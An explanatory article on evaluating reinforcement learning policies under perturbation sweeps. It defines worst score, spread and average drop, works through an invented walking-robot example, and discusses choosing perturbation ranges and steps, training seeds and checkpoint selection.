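# Measuring how a learned policy degrades under perturbation: worst score, spread and average drop

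## The sweep and the three metrics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes what the agent observes and returns an action. Engineers usually train policies in a simulator, where the sensors work and the floor is level, and then need to know how much worse the policy will do in harder conditions. A common test is a sweep, in which they disturb one part of the task with increasing strength and record the results at each step. Researchers often condense the results into three numbers: the worst score over runs, the standard deviation of the scores at a fixed strength of disturbance, and the average drop from the undisturbed score.

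### A walking robot with noisy sensors

The Walker, a standard example, is a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a plane. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a suite of test tasks for robust reinforcement learning, describes it as a torso, thighs, legs and feet connected by six hinges. At every time step the policy receives 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body parts, and returns six torques. One attempt at the task is called an episode. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot walks a 100-metre track and earns one point per metre, and that the episode ends when it falls or reaches the end of the track. Its score is the total number of points, and higher is better.

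A perturbation is a deliberate change to some part of the task, and its strength is its size on a stated scale. In this example, the simulator adds a random number to each sensor reading before the policy receives it. The number follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the strength is its standard deviation. At strength zero the readings are exact. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, offers this kind of noise as one of two defaults. Only the readings change, while the robot's body and the floor stay the same. Other perturbations alter the action after the policy has chosen it, or the dynamics (the physics of the task), such as the friction of the floor or the mass of the torso.

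A policy that learns to walk with exact sensors and then has to use noisy ones faces a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a walker that trains on carpet and later has to cross ice. Even modest noise can do real damage. When Gu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and then 0.15 to the observations of HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, performance fell quickly, and it fell most when the policy had been trained without the noise.

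The tester freezes the policy before the sweep starts. If the policy kept learning, its score at a high noise strength would reflect both the damage from the noise and whatever it had learned during the sweep. This also matters when reading other people's results. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses HalfCheetah tests with noise on the observations, the actions and the rewards. In the reward tests, the noise was present only during training, and the policies trained with it did better than the ordinary policy in a noiseless evaluation. That result compares differently trained policies, so it does not measure how one fixed policy degrades.

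Scores also depend on the training seed, the random starting point of one complete training. Two seeds give two policies that may walk quite differently, even if the rest of the algorithm is the same. Pinto and colleagues remarked that on hard tasks such as the Walker, only a small fraction of trainings led to a stable walk. Scores can therefore differ because the noise varied between episodes or because the policies themselves differ. In the worked example below, a run is one episode of one frozen policy from one seed, with fresh noise each time. Elsewhere a run may be a seed or a draw of the perturbation, so whoever publishes a sweep has to say which.

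### From runs to a table of scores

Write x(i,k) for the score of run i at strength k. With n runs at each strength, the raw result of a sweep is a table with one row per strength and n scores in each row. The mean of a row is

m(k) = [x(1,k) + x(2,k) + … + x(n,k)] / n

and m(0), the mean with no perturbation, is the baseline. A plot of m(k) against k is the degradation curve.

*CORE-RL* (2026) contains a small real sweep of this kind. A policy trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, had to steer a simulated robot to a goal while uniform noise of strength 0, 0.05 or 0.10 disturbed its readings of the state. Over 10,000 episodes at each strength, the policy failed to reach the goal in 0%, 1.3% and 8.5% of episodes, so the second increase in noise did more damage than the first. The benchmark also records safety failures. Counting those as well raises the failure rates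 for the same episodes to 10.6%, 25.5% and 31.8%, and the first increase in noise then does more damage than the second. Because the choice of score changes both the size of the loss and the shape of the curve, the score has to be chosen before any metric.

### Policy A, worked by hand

The data for Policy A are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The policy controls the walking robot, and the tester runs it five times at each of five noise strengths.

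| Strength k | Scores in five runs | Mean m(k) | Spread s(k) | Worst score at k | Drop m(0) − m(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94, 95, 95, 95, 96 | 95 | 0.7 | 94 | – |
| 0.05 | 92, 93, 94, 95, 96 | 94 | 1.6 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 88, 90, 91, 92, 94 | 91 | 2.2 | 88 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 10, 85, 88, 88, 89 | 72 | 34.7 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.20 | 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 | 10 | 3.8 | 5 | 85 |

Noise up to 0.10 has little effect. At 0.15 the robot covers most of the track in four runs and falls after 10 metres in one. At 0.20 it falls early in every run.

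A cliff like the one between 0.10 and 0.20 is plausible. *ARB4WM* (2026) disturbed the visual input of four agents on 20 simulated control tasks. On some of those tasks, performance collapsed abruptly once the perturbation passed a small threshold, but the averages over tasks hid these collapses. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for robot policies that work from camera images and a written instruction. Under motion blur of three increasing severities, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% of its undisturbed success rate. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept near 68% at all three severities, so it lost about a third of its success to the mildest blur and almost nothing more as the blur increased.

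The worst score is the easiest of the three to compute. It is the minimum of x(i,k), and it comes in two versions:

worst score at strength k = minimum of x(i,k) over the runs i

worst score of the sweep = minimum of x(i,k) over all i and all k

For Policy A, the worst score at 0.15 is 10, and the worst score of the whole sweep is 5, from a run at 0.20. The worst score measures how badly the policy did in its worst observed run. Nothing in the table rules out that a sixth run would have ended after 3 metres at 0.15, or after 20 metres at 0.10.

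The spread is the sample standard deviation of the scores in one row:

s(k) = √( { [x(1,k) − m(k)]² + … + [x(n,k) − m(k)]² } / (n − 1) )

At strength 0.15 the mean is 72, so the five scores lie −62, 13, 16, 16 and 17 points away from it. The squares are 3844, 169, 256, 256 and 289, which add up to 4814. Four fifths of that sum comes from the one run in which the robot fell early. Dividing by 4 gives 1203.5, and the square root is 34.7. The divisor is n − 1 because the mean is calculated from the same five scores and therefore lies a little closer to them than the true mean would. Some people divide by n instead. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of programs that carry out tasks with language models, defines variance over seeds that way. With only five runs, this lowers the result from 34.7 to 31.0.

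The spread is the standard deviation of the scores from repeated runs under the same conditions. It is calculated separately at each perturbation strength, so Policy A has five spreads, and a standard deviation of 3.8 can't be interpreted without knowing the strength. Here, 3.8 is the spread at 0.20, where the scores are similar because the robot falls early in every run. A small spread is therefore a good sign only if the mean score is also good.

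The average drop compares the policy with its own undisturbed performance. With K nonzero strengths in the sweep,

D = (1/K) × the sum of [m(0) − m(k)] over the K nonzero strengths

Policy A has K = 4 and drops of 1, 4, 23 and 85 points, so D = (1 + 4 + 23 + 85)/4 = 28.25. Subtracting the mean of the four perturbed means, 66.75, from the baseline of 95 gives the same figure. The average excludes strength zero because its drop is zero by definition and would only lower D.

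D is the average drop in the policy's score over the strengths in the sweep. No single strength in Policy A's sweep lowers the score by close to 28 points. Strength 0.20 alone accounts for three quarters of the total drop, and if the tester had stopped at 0.10, D would have been 2.5.

Published averages often pool many sweeps. Chen and colleagues ran each of their seven policies through 22 perturbations at three severities, for a total of 13,200 perturbed episodes per policy, and used 200 undisturbed episodes as the baseline. They calculate the average drop but subtract in the other direction, so a loss is negative. The losses ran from 34.3 to 45.3 percentage points. The average drop can distinguish policies with similar baselines. CogACT succeeded slightly less often than AVA-VLA in undisturbed episodes (94% against 95%) but clearly more often in perturbed ones (58.3% against 49.7%).

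The three metrics carry separate information only if the score can take more than two values. Suppose each episode in *CORE-RL* counts as a run, scored 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for missing it. At noise 0.10 the worst score is 0, but it would also be 0 if only one episode in 10,000 had failed. The spread, about 0.28, is almost entirely determined by the failure rate p through the formula √(p(1 − p)), so it adds no information beyond the mean. Only the average drop remains informative, at 4.9 percentage points over the two nonzero strengths. Policy A's score can be anything from 0 to 100, so its fall at 0.15 affects each of the three metrics differently.

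### Similar names, other formulas

Other authors use the same terms for different calculations, so it is easy to compare figures that measure different things. The survey *AI Agent Systems*, for instance, defines "worst success" as the lowest outcome for each task over the perturbations, averaged over the tasks. An agent can do very badly on one task and still have a respectable worst success, because the other tasks pull the average up. The worst score over a whole sweep is the single lowest score, so better results elsewhere don't raise it.

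Standard deviation is even more ambiguous. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), a study of language models, computes it over the original and perturbed versions of the same input, so it includes strength zero. A rough equivalent for Policy A would be the standard deviation of its five means, 95, 94, 91, 72 and 10, which is 36.1. This is close to the spread of 34.7 at strength 0.15, but the two have different causes. The 36.1 reflects the decline of the means as the noise grows, and it would be just as large if all five runs at each strength had scored the same. The 34.7 comes from differences among runs at one strength. The same study also uses a relative drop, the loss divided by the original performance, which for Policy A would be 28.25/95, or about 30%. All the robustness metrics the study examined gave similar trends in its data, so the choice of metric does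 not always matter, but it does for a table like Policy A's.

Some papers use hybrid metrics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) tests each agent at 20 values of a physical parameter, with 100 episodes at each value. At each value it takes the 10% quantile, the score that about a tenth of the episodes fall below, and then it computes the area under the curve of those quantiles. The result reflects the low-scoring episodes at each value of the parameter but averages over the values.

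### Why robust reinforcement learning looks at the worst case

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one environment, where the return is the total reward of an episode. Robust reinforcement learning starts from a set of environments. The designer does not know which of them the policy will meet, and wants one that does tolerably in all of them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust learning algorithms, state the classical objective in a form that amounts to this:

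max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

Here π is a policy, 𝒫 is the set of environments (for the walker, perhaps every floor from carpet to ice), and J(π, P) is the expected return of π in environment P. The formula works from the inside out. Take one policy, find the environment in the set where its expected return is lowest, and note that return. Do the same for every other policy, and keep the one with the highest noted value. (Strictly the inner operation is an infimum, because an infinite set may have no lowest member.)

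Pinto and colleagues object to the alternative of maximising the average return over the set, because it is neutral about risk and assumes that the designer knows how likely each environment is. In an invented example, one policy scores 95 on carpet and 5 on ice, and another scores 80 on both. If ice makes up 1% of the floors, the first policy averages 94.1 and looks far better, although it falls almost every time it meets ice. If the guess of 1% was wrong and half the floors are icy, it averages 50. The worst-case objective picks the second policy in both situations and needs no guess about the proportions.

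The set of disturbances needs a boundary. If it admits any disturbance at all, every policy has a worst case of complete failure, so the robust objective is only as meaningful as the set it is defined over. Pinto and colleagues, who train a second program to push the robot over, note that with enough force this program can always prevent the task. Robust training can also lower average performance. Zouitine and colleagues tested several algorithms over a grid of frictions and masses and reported each one's worst-case and average scores, scaled so that the ordinary algorithm TD3 scores 0 and a robust one, M2TD3, scores 1. Averaged over five tasks, the method of Pinto and colleagues scored 0.33 in the worst case but −0.30 on average performance, and it fell below TD3's average in three of the five. Domain randomisation, which trains on environments drawn at random from the set without trying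 to optimise the worst case, scored 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average performance. Results varied widely between training seeds in several tasks, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but the loss of average performance by Pinto and colleagues' method on HalfCheetah (−1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.54) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The worst score of a sweep differs from the inner minimum of the formula, though the two are similar and people sometimes treat them as the same. The inner minimum is the lowest *expected* return over environments, so luck within an environment averages out, whereas the worst score comes from one run and includes that run's luck. If Policy A's five strengths were the whole set, the best estimate of the inner minimum would be the lowest mean, 10, while the worst score is 5. The true worst case is the lowest expected score that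 any allowed perturbation could produce, whether or not anyone tested it. If the allowed set includes noise that an adversary picks to trip the robot, that value could be well under 10, even at strengths where random noise does little harm.

Between the average and the minimum lie the risk-based measures. The usual one is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define as

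CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ VaR_α(X) ]

where VaR_α(X) is the α-quantile of the scores X. In words, it is the average score in the worst fraction α of cases. For Policy A at strength 0.15, the worst 40% of five runs is the two lowest, so the CVaR is (10 + 85)/2 = 47.5. With α at 20% it would be the worst score itself. Chan and colleagues keep risk apart from dispersion, the width of the distribution, because a measure of width can miss a thin tail of disasters. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated episodes of a fixed policy, on the grounds that someone who defends a network worries mostly about the bad days.

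Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures a robustness test should report. Gu and colleagues list risk-based, worst-case and average performance as alternative formulations, but mostly use plain performance in the environment where the policy has to work. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) reports the return without perturbation and two worst-case returns, one based on the training method's internal estimate and one from running the learned policy in the perturbed environments. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act requires robustness in high-risk sectors but gives no detailed methods for assessing it. They devised their own measures for agents that manage congestion on a power grid.

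## Choosing the perturbation, its range and its steps

For the same policy and formula, the average drop depends heavily on where the sweep stops, as in the example of Policy A. A published score therefore needs an exact description of the perturbation. The RobustRLlib library offers a good template, in which Chen and colleagues specify every test by seven fields: source, factor, mode, magnitude (strength), resampling rule, an optional schedule, and a seed. The seed fixes the perturbation's random numbers so that others can repeat them, and is separate from the training seed.

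| Field | Meaning | Policy A's sweep | Gravity test in RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | part of the task that changes | observation | dynamics |
| Factor | quantity within that part | all 17 sensor readings | gravity |
| Mode | how the tester sets the change | random, Gaussian with mean zero | fixed multiplier |
| Magnitude | size of the change | standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.20 | × 0.6 to × 1.4 |
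| Resampling rule | when a new value applies | every time step | never within an episode |
| Schedule | how the strength varies during an episode | constant | constant |
| Seed | start of the random number sequence | any recorded number | not needed, because gravity involves no random draw |

### Which part of the task to disturb

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* derives the possible sources from a single time step of the task:

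p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A perturbation can change any factor on the right, though the first applies only at the start of an episode, since the dynamics produce the later states. For the walking robot, the tester could start it off balance, add noise to its sensors, run the policy with less precise arithmetic, put ice on the track, or change how it earns points. If obstacles always shift by one cell per step, their movement is part of the ordinary task, and only a change to that rule is a perturbation.

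Less precise arithmetic can serve as a perturbation in a test of a frozen policy, because freezing fixes only what the policy has learned, not the software that runs it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, tested such changes on agents built from a small language model. After training, they pruned the model (removed parts of it) or quantised it (stored its numbers with fewer bits), as companies do to save computing costs. Removing 20% of the channels in its feed-forward layers cut success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 57% to about 2%.

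Chen and colleagues instead divide the task into six sources: observations, actions, dynamics, reward or cost, latency (delays), and semantics, which covers the look of a scene and the position of a goal. RobustRLlib files motor noise under actions, while *A Unified Taxonomy* files it under dynamics, because it defines the action as whatever the policy chose and treats everything after that as the world's response. Both are defensible, but a claim that a policy is "robust to dynamics changes" could then refer to noisy motors or to icy ground. The taxonomy also splits changes to what a camera sees across three sources. A new background colour belongs to the initial state, a moving lamp to the dynamics, and a shifted camera to the observation. A report should therefore name the factor that was changed as well as its source.

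It can also matter whether the perturbation is applied before or after the simulator clips commands that exceed the motor's limits. Among RobustRLlib's tests for the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, some disturb the action after clipping and one disturbs the command before it. Suppose the limit is 1, the policy outputs 1.5, and the perturbation subtracts 0.2. If the perturbation is applied before clipping, the command falls to 1.3 and the motor still delivers 1, so the perturbation has no effect. If it is applied after clipping, the motor delivers 0.8.

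### Disturbing the test or disturbing the training

Gu and colleagues distinguish post-training disturbances, which are present only during the test, from in-training disturbances, which are present while the policy learns. A degradation curve requires post-training disturbances. People confuse the two kinds mostly when the disturbance affects the reward.

A frozen policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions, so reward noise during a test changes the recorded score but not the policy's behavior. If the simulator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each of 1,000 rewards, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √1000, or about 3 points. That is less than 0.1% of HalfCheetah's undisturbed return of 5,751 in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

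Training with reward noise produces a different policy. For the HalfCheetah tests mentioned earlier, *A Unified Taxonomy* lists returns of 6,812 and 6,351 after training with reward noise of 0.10 and 0.15, so the formula for the average drop would give a negative number, as if noise had improved a fixed policy's performance. Chen and colleagues likewise apply reward noise and delayed rewards only during training, and test the resulting policies on the ordinary task. Sensor and motor delays can affect a frozen policy, so they belong in a normal sweep.

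### Random, fixed or adversarial, and for how long

A perturbation can be a random draw, a fixed value, or a value that an adversary picks to do as much damage as possible. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, compared random and adversarial faults in the joints of legged robots. Most of their policies came from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded data and never tries anything out itself. The fault changes the action a to

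a′ = a + δ ⊙ a

where δ holds one number per joint and ⊙ multiplies joint by joint. The strength ε is the largest allowed size of these numbers. At ε = 0.3, each motor delivers between 70% and 130% of the torque that the policy asks for.

One Hopper policy, trained with TD3+BC, scored 3,597 on average without a fault, 2,027 with random faults of strength ε = 0.3, and 424 with a fault of the same strength found by an adversarial search. Strength alone is therefore a poor measure of how severe a fault is. These figures fit the ranking by Gu and colleagues, who rate random disturbances as easy and adversarial ones as hard.

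Ayabe and colleagues hold δ constant for a whole episode, as one would expect of a worn motor. This choice affects the spread as well as the mean. The standard deviation of the Hopper's episode scores was 93 without faults and 1,394 with random ones, because some episodes drew a harmless δ and others a crippling one. With the adversarial fault it was only 78, partly because every episode had the same δ and partly because the scores were too low to vary much. If the simulator drew a new δ at every step, the errors would largely cancel. Over 1,000 steps, their average would have a standard deviation about 3% as large as that of a single draw. Noise at every step is therefore a different test, but it can still do harm by shaking a robot that would have coped with a steady pull to one side.

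Chen and colleagues draw new sensor noise at every step, keep a sensor's bias fixed for an episode, and draw physical quantities such as mass at the start of an episode. This is a sensible default because it resembles real machines, where a miscalibrated sensor stays miscalibrated and a robot's mass doesn't change from one step to the next.

Their Hopper tests include one that holds motor strength at 80% for the whole episode, one that lowers it steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, and one that cycles it between 80% and 120%. All three reach 80%, but their averages over a full episode are 80%, 90% and 100%. A policy that falls at step 200 of the steady decline has never had less than 96% of its motor strength, so its low score doesn't measure how it would do at 80%.

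### Why equal numbers are not equally severe

For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues sort 220 test configurations into four levels, Q1 to Q4, by distance from the normal setting. The rows below are a selection.

| Factor and task | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, three walking and running robots | 10% lighter or heavier | 20% lighter or heavier | 30% lighter or heavier | 40% lighter or heavier |
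| Motor strength, robot arm | × 0.4 | × 0.2 | × 0.1 | × 2 |
| Motor strength, U-shaped maze | × 0.8 | × 1.2 | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
| Dry friction, U-shaped maze | 10 N | 20 N | 30 N | 40 N |
| Dry friction, open maze | 30 N | 45 N | 60 N | 75 N |
| Adversarial action, U-shaped maze | oppose the action (0.6) | oppose movement to the goal (0.6) | oppose movement to the goal (0.8) | rotate the action by 70° |

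The gravity row is close to ideal, with even steps in both directions, but it puts lighter and heavier gravity in the same level. A policy may cope with one and not the other, so it is better to plot the two directions separately. The other rows are harder to read as a scale. Friction of 30 N is level three in one maze and level one in the other. In the U-shaped maze, motor strengths of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally far from normal but are in different levels. For the robot arm, × 2 is the furthest setting from normal by subtraction but the closest by ratio, since the other three settings weaken the motor 2.5, 5 and 10 times. The adversarial row has no natural order, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The levels are good enough for averages over many tasks, but readers can't use them to compare Q3 in one row with Q3 in another.

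Noise with the same standard deviation may not be an equally strong change to two different signals. *A Unified Taxonomy* calculates the relative losses in the HalfCheetah tests by Gu and colleagues. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return by 84% when it affected the observations and by 34% when it affected the actions. At 0.15, the losses were 89% and 47%. These results don't establish that the policy copes worse with disturbed observations than with disturbed actions, because the two signals have different scales. An action in this task runs from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.10 is a twentieth of the full range. The observations include both angles and speeds, and 0.10 is nearly six degrees for an angle but may be negligible for the speed of a fast-moving joint.

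RobustRLlib can address this second difficulty by setting the noise on each reading to a fraction c of that reading's usual standard deviation, so that c = 0.10 means a tenth of the normal variation everywhere. The shape of the noise also matters, because uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10 has a standard deviation of only 0.10/√3, or 0.058, and is milder than Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their reward tests, where they match Gaussian noise of 0.5 with a uniform range of ±0.866, but their Hopper observation tests use 0.10 for both.

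Even a careful measurement of how much the input has changed isn't enough to determine how severe the change is. Chen and colleagues trained a robot policy to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms, and scored it by how closely its joints followed a recorded demonstration. The strongest blur changed the camera images by 13% and cut performance to a third of normal. Changing the brightness altered the same images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Presumably blur removes the edges that the policy uses to find the battery, while a brighter picture still has them.

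The severity of a perturbation also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues stored their ordinarily trained agents' numbers in six bits, the agents kept 79% of their success in the online shop and 99% in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

A tester can compare perturbations on different scales by finding the strength at which each causes the same drop in score, such as half the baseline. Policy A's baseline is 95, so half is 47.5. Its mean score falls from 72 at a noise level of 0.15 to 10 at 0.20, and a straight line between those points crosses 47.5 at about 0.17. If cutting friction to a third of its normal value also halves the score, the tester can then ask whether noise of 0.17 or a floor that slippery is more likely in use.

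### How far the range should go

Policy A's drops of 1, 4, 23 and 85 points make it easy to calculate how the range affects its average drop.

| Highest strength in the sweep | Average drop |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 |
| 0.15 | (1 + 4 + 23)/3 = 9.3 |
| 0.20 | (1 + 4 + 23 + 85)/4 = 28.25 |

The range can decide a comparison between policies too. *A Unified Taxonomy* re-examines a test in which agents for a simulated robot hand had to cope with a moved camera. In the easy version, two of them, SGQN and PIE-G, lost nearly the same share of their success, 18% and 17%. In the hard version SGQN lost 43% and PIE-G 81%. A test that stopped at "easy" would have called it a draw. (The undisturbed scores are estimates read off published learning curves, but a gap of this size doesn't depend on them.)

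Once a policy fails completely, its score can't fall much further and the curve saturates, so widening the range beyond that point adds little information. Ayabe and colleagues tested adversarial faults with ε from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The Hopper and HalfCheetah scores levelled off around ε = 0.3. The four-legged Ant's scores kept falling, and at ε = 0.5 its policies trained on expert data scored below zero.

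Differences between policies are hard to see when scores are near zero. A training method that Wang and colleagues designed to make agents robust reached 56% success in the online shop with six-bit numbers, compared with 45% for ordinary training. With four bits, every method fell to single digits, so an eleven-point gap was no longer possible. Wang and colleagues call differences in this range less informative. A flat curve near zero can also look like stability. In the robot-hand tests, an agent called VRL3 had about 90% success in its training scene and 0% in both the easy and the hard version of a colour change. Its score did not drop between the two versions because it was already zero.

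Saturated points also distort the average drop. If the tester extends Policy A's sweep to 0.25 and 0.30 and the mean stays at 10, two more drops of 85 raise the average from 28.25 to 47.2. The new runs add no information beyond the runs at 0.20. With enough such points, the average approaches 85 for any policy with this baseline and this floor, whether it collapses at 0.10 or at 0.20. One saturated point is enough to show where the floor is. A range so mild that no policy loses anything also makes all policies look alike.

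The best guide to the range is a measurement from where the policy will work. For the two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues found a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians in the hardware logs. They put both at Q2, so Q1 is milder than the real machine and Q3 and Q4 are harsher. If similar logs for the walking robot showed sensor noise of 0.05, Policy A's collapse at 0.20 would occur at four times the usual noise, and the tester might reasonably treat it as a remote risk. If the usual noise were 0.15, the robot would already fall early in one run out of five.

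Without such logs, the next best reference point is the range of conditions used in training. Chen and colleagues use it for a simulated humanoid. Several of their policies were trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds and tested at 80. The same policies were trained with body masses between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal and tested at 1.5. This comparison shows how far a test is from the training conditions, but not how far it is from the conditions the policy will face in use. The training range also differs between policies. One method in the main comparison trains with gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, so the Q1 gravity tests cover conditions it has trained on but are new to a policy trained only at normal gravity.

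It is also worth checking whether the range includes both increases and decreases. In one example by Gu and colleagues, gravity for the Ant starts at a random value between 9.81 and 19.82 m/s², roughly one to two times that of Earth. Testing over this range doesn't show how the robot copes with weaker gravity.

### Spacing, and when to fix it

The steps between strengths affect the average drop even when the range stays the same. If the tester had run Policy A only at 0.10 and 0.20, the average drop would be (4 + 85)/2 = 44.5 instead of 28.25. The curve would also be a straight line from 91 to 10, which would hide that the robot still walks most of the track at 0.15 in four runs out of five.

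Even steps are a sensible start for a quantity that adds up, such as noise or delay. For multipliers, equal ratios are often better, so that 0.5 and 2 count as equally far from the normal value of 1. Even steps in bit count already give equal ratios, because each bit removed halves the number of distinct values. Going from six bits to four reduces them from 64 to 16, which makes the stored numbers about four times coarser.

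Extra points are most useful where the curve bends. For Policy A, most should lie between 0.10 and 0.20, with hardly any below 0.05. These points should appear in the plot but be left out of the average drop. If the tester added 0.16, 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 to the average, half of the eight strengths would lie in the short range where the robot loses its footing, and the average drop would almost certainly rise just because of the choice of strengths. Alternatively, the tester can include the extra points and weight each strength by the width of the interval it represents.

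The grid for the average has to be fixed before the results are known. Ayabe and colleagues chose their test strengths, 0.3 for the Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for the Ant, after looking at the curves of policies trained on the same expert data as the policies in their main results. They openly explain that they wanted strengths that did clear damage, but the size of the damage then depends partly on that selection. The robots are also tested at different strengths, and in a later experiment the Ant's strength drops to 0.3. As a result, the same TD3+BC policy for the Ant, with an undisturbed score of 4,715, has an adversarial score of −1,209 in one table and 1,432 in another.

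A small pilot avoids most of this. The tester runs a coarse sweep on a policy outside the comparison, for instance one from a spare training seed, to find roughly where the score starts to fall and where it reaches the floor. Using these results and the deployment measurements, the tester writes down the seven fields and the list of strengths, then runs every policy on that same list, as Chen and colleagues do with their fixed grid. If one policy collapses between two of the strengths, the tester can add runs there, as long as the report marks them as later additions.

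## Deciding what counts as a run

A tester who repeats a sweep with the same perturbation, range and steps will still get different scores, because several parts of the test are random. The worst score and the spread "over runs" depend on which of these parts the tester lets vary between runs.

### Three layers of chance

The outermost layer is the training seed, which sets the policy's starting parameters and the random exploration during training. The next layer is the perturbation draw, such as which motors are weak and by how much. The innermost layer is the episode, which includes the starting posture, random events in the simulator and any randomness in the policy's choice of actions.

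The perturbation draw is not always a separate layer of variation. Sensor noise that changes at every time step belongs to the episode. A fault that lasts a whole episode can be repeated in several episodes, and the tester needs that repetition to separate the fault's effect from other luck. This layer can be the largest, as it probably was in the Hopper tests with random joint faults by Ayabe and colleagues.

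Someone deciding whether to approve a finished robot needs scores over many episodes of its policy. Scores over training seeds describe the training algorithm, which matters to anyone who will train again or wants to compare algorithms. Chan and colleagues therefore measure variability across training runs separately from variability across episodes of a fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* follows them, using the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) for training runs and CVaR for episodes. An algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, five seeds might give five policies that all average 80 but fall in one episode out of ten, or five very steady policies whose averages range from 40 to 95.

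### How averaging changes the spread

The law of total variance splits the variance of a single score X into a part from the seeds and a part from the episodes:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | seed]) + E[Var(X | seed)]

The first term is the variance of the policies' long-run average scores. The second is the variance of episode scores within one policy, averaged over policies. Suppose the long-run averages have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, and episode scores within each seed have a standard deviation of 30. If each episode comes from a new seed, the episode scores have a variance of 10² + 30² = 1,000 and a standard deviation of 31.6.

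Many researchers average each seed's episodes and then calculate the standard deviation of these averages. Averaging E episodes divides the variance between episodes of the same seed by E and leaves the variance between seeds unchanged, so the variance of the averages is 100 + 900/E.

| Episodes averaged per seed | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 12.0 |
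| 100 | 10.4 |
| no limit | 10.0 |

Two teams could thus test the same algorithm on the same task and publish standard deviations of 31.6 and 12.0, both correct. A reader who knows the number of episodes and their variance can work backwards: 12.0² is about 145, and subtracting 900/20 leaves 100, the variance due to the seeds. (With five seeds this is only a rough estimate.)

If the perturbation draw is a separate layer, it adds a third term. With F different faults per policy and E episodes under each fault, the variance of a policy's average is

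V(seed) + V(fault)/F + V(episode)/(F × E)

Repeating the same fault averages out only the variation between episodes with that fault. A tester who can run 100 episodes per policy should normally use 100 different faults once each, unless the aim is to measure how much of the variance comes from the faults.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the same problem for language models, where questions differ in difficulty and the model may answer the same question differently each time. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and asking it six times cuts it by five ninths. Further repeats can never bring the cut above two thirds. The arithmetic is the same for robot policies whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across training seeds, so after a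 few episodes per policy, adding seeds reduces the variance much more than adding episodes.

Averaging also hides the worst episode. If a policy scores 95 in 19 episodes and falls after 5 metres in the twentieth, its average is 90.5, the same as a policy that scores 90.5 every time. The first policy's worst score is 5 if a run is an episode, but 90.5 if a run is a seed. Someone who reads that the worst score over five runs was 90.5 could easily conclude that the robot never fell.

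### Freezing the policy and pairing the runs

The tester must choose in advance which version of the policy to freeze, because performance can fluctuate until the end of training. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports results for two variants of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on two tasks. Over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), the median standard deviation of a single seed's return was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the variant and the task.

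Picking the best checkpoint makes the policy look better than it is, since part of its high score was luck. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a case where this reversed a ranking. The published scores of the algorithm CURL were the best of ten evaluations during training. An older algorithm, DER, scored far higher than CURL when evaluated the same way. Always freezing the final checkpoint avoids the problem. A team that prefers to keep the best checkpoint should choose it using separate episodes, then run the sweep with new ones.

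The same objection applies to training five policies and reporting the best. Agarwal and colleagues point out that "train five times and keep the best" is a different algorithm from "train once", and that five trainings count as only one run of the first algorithm.

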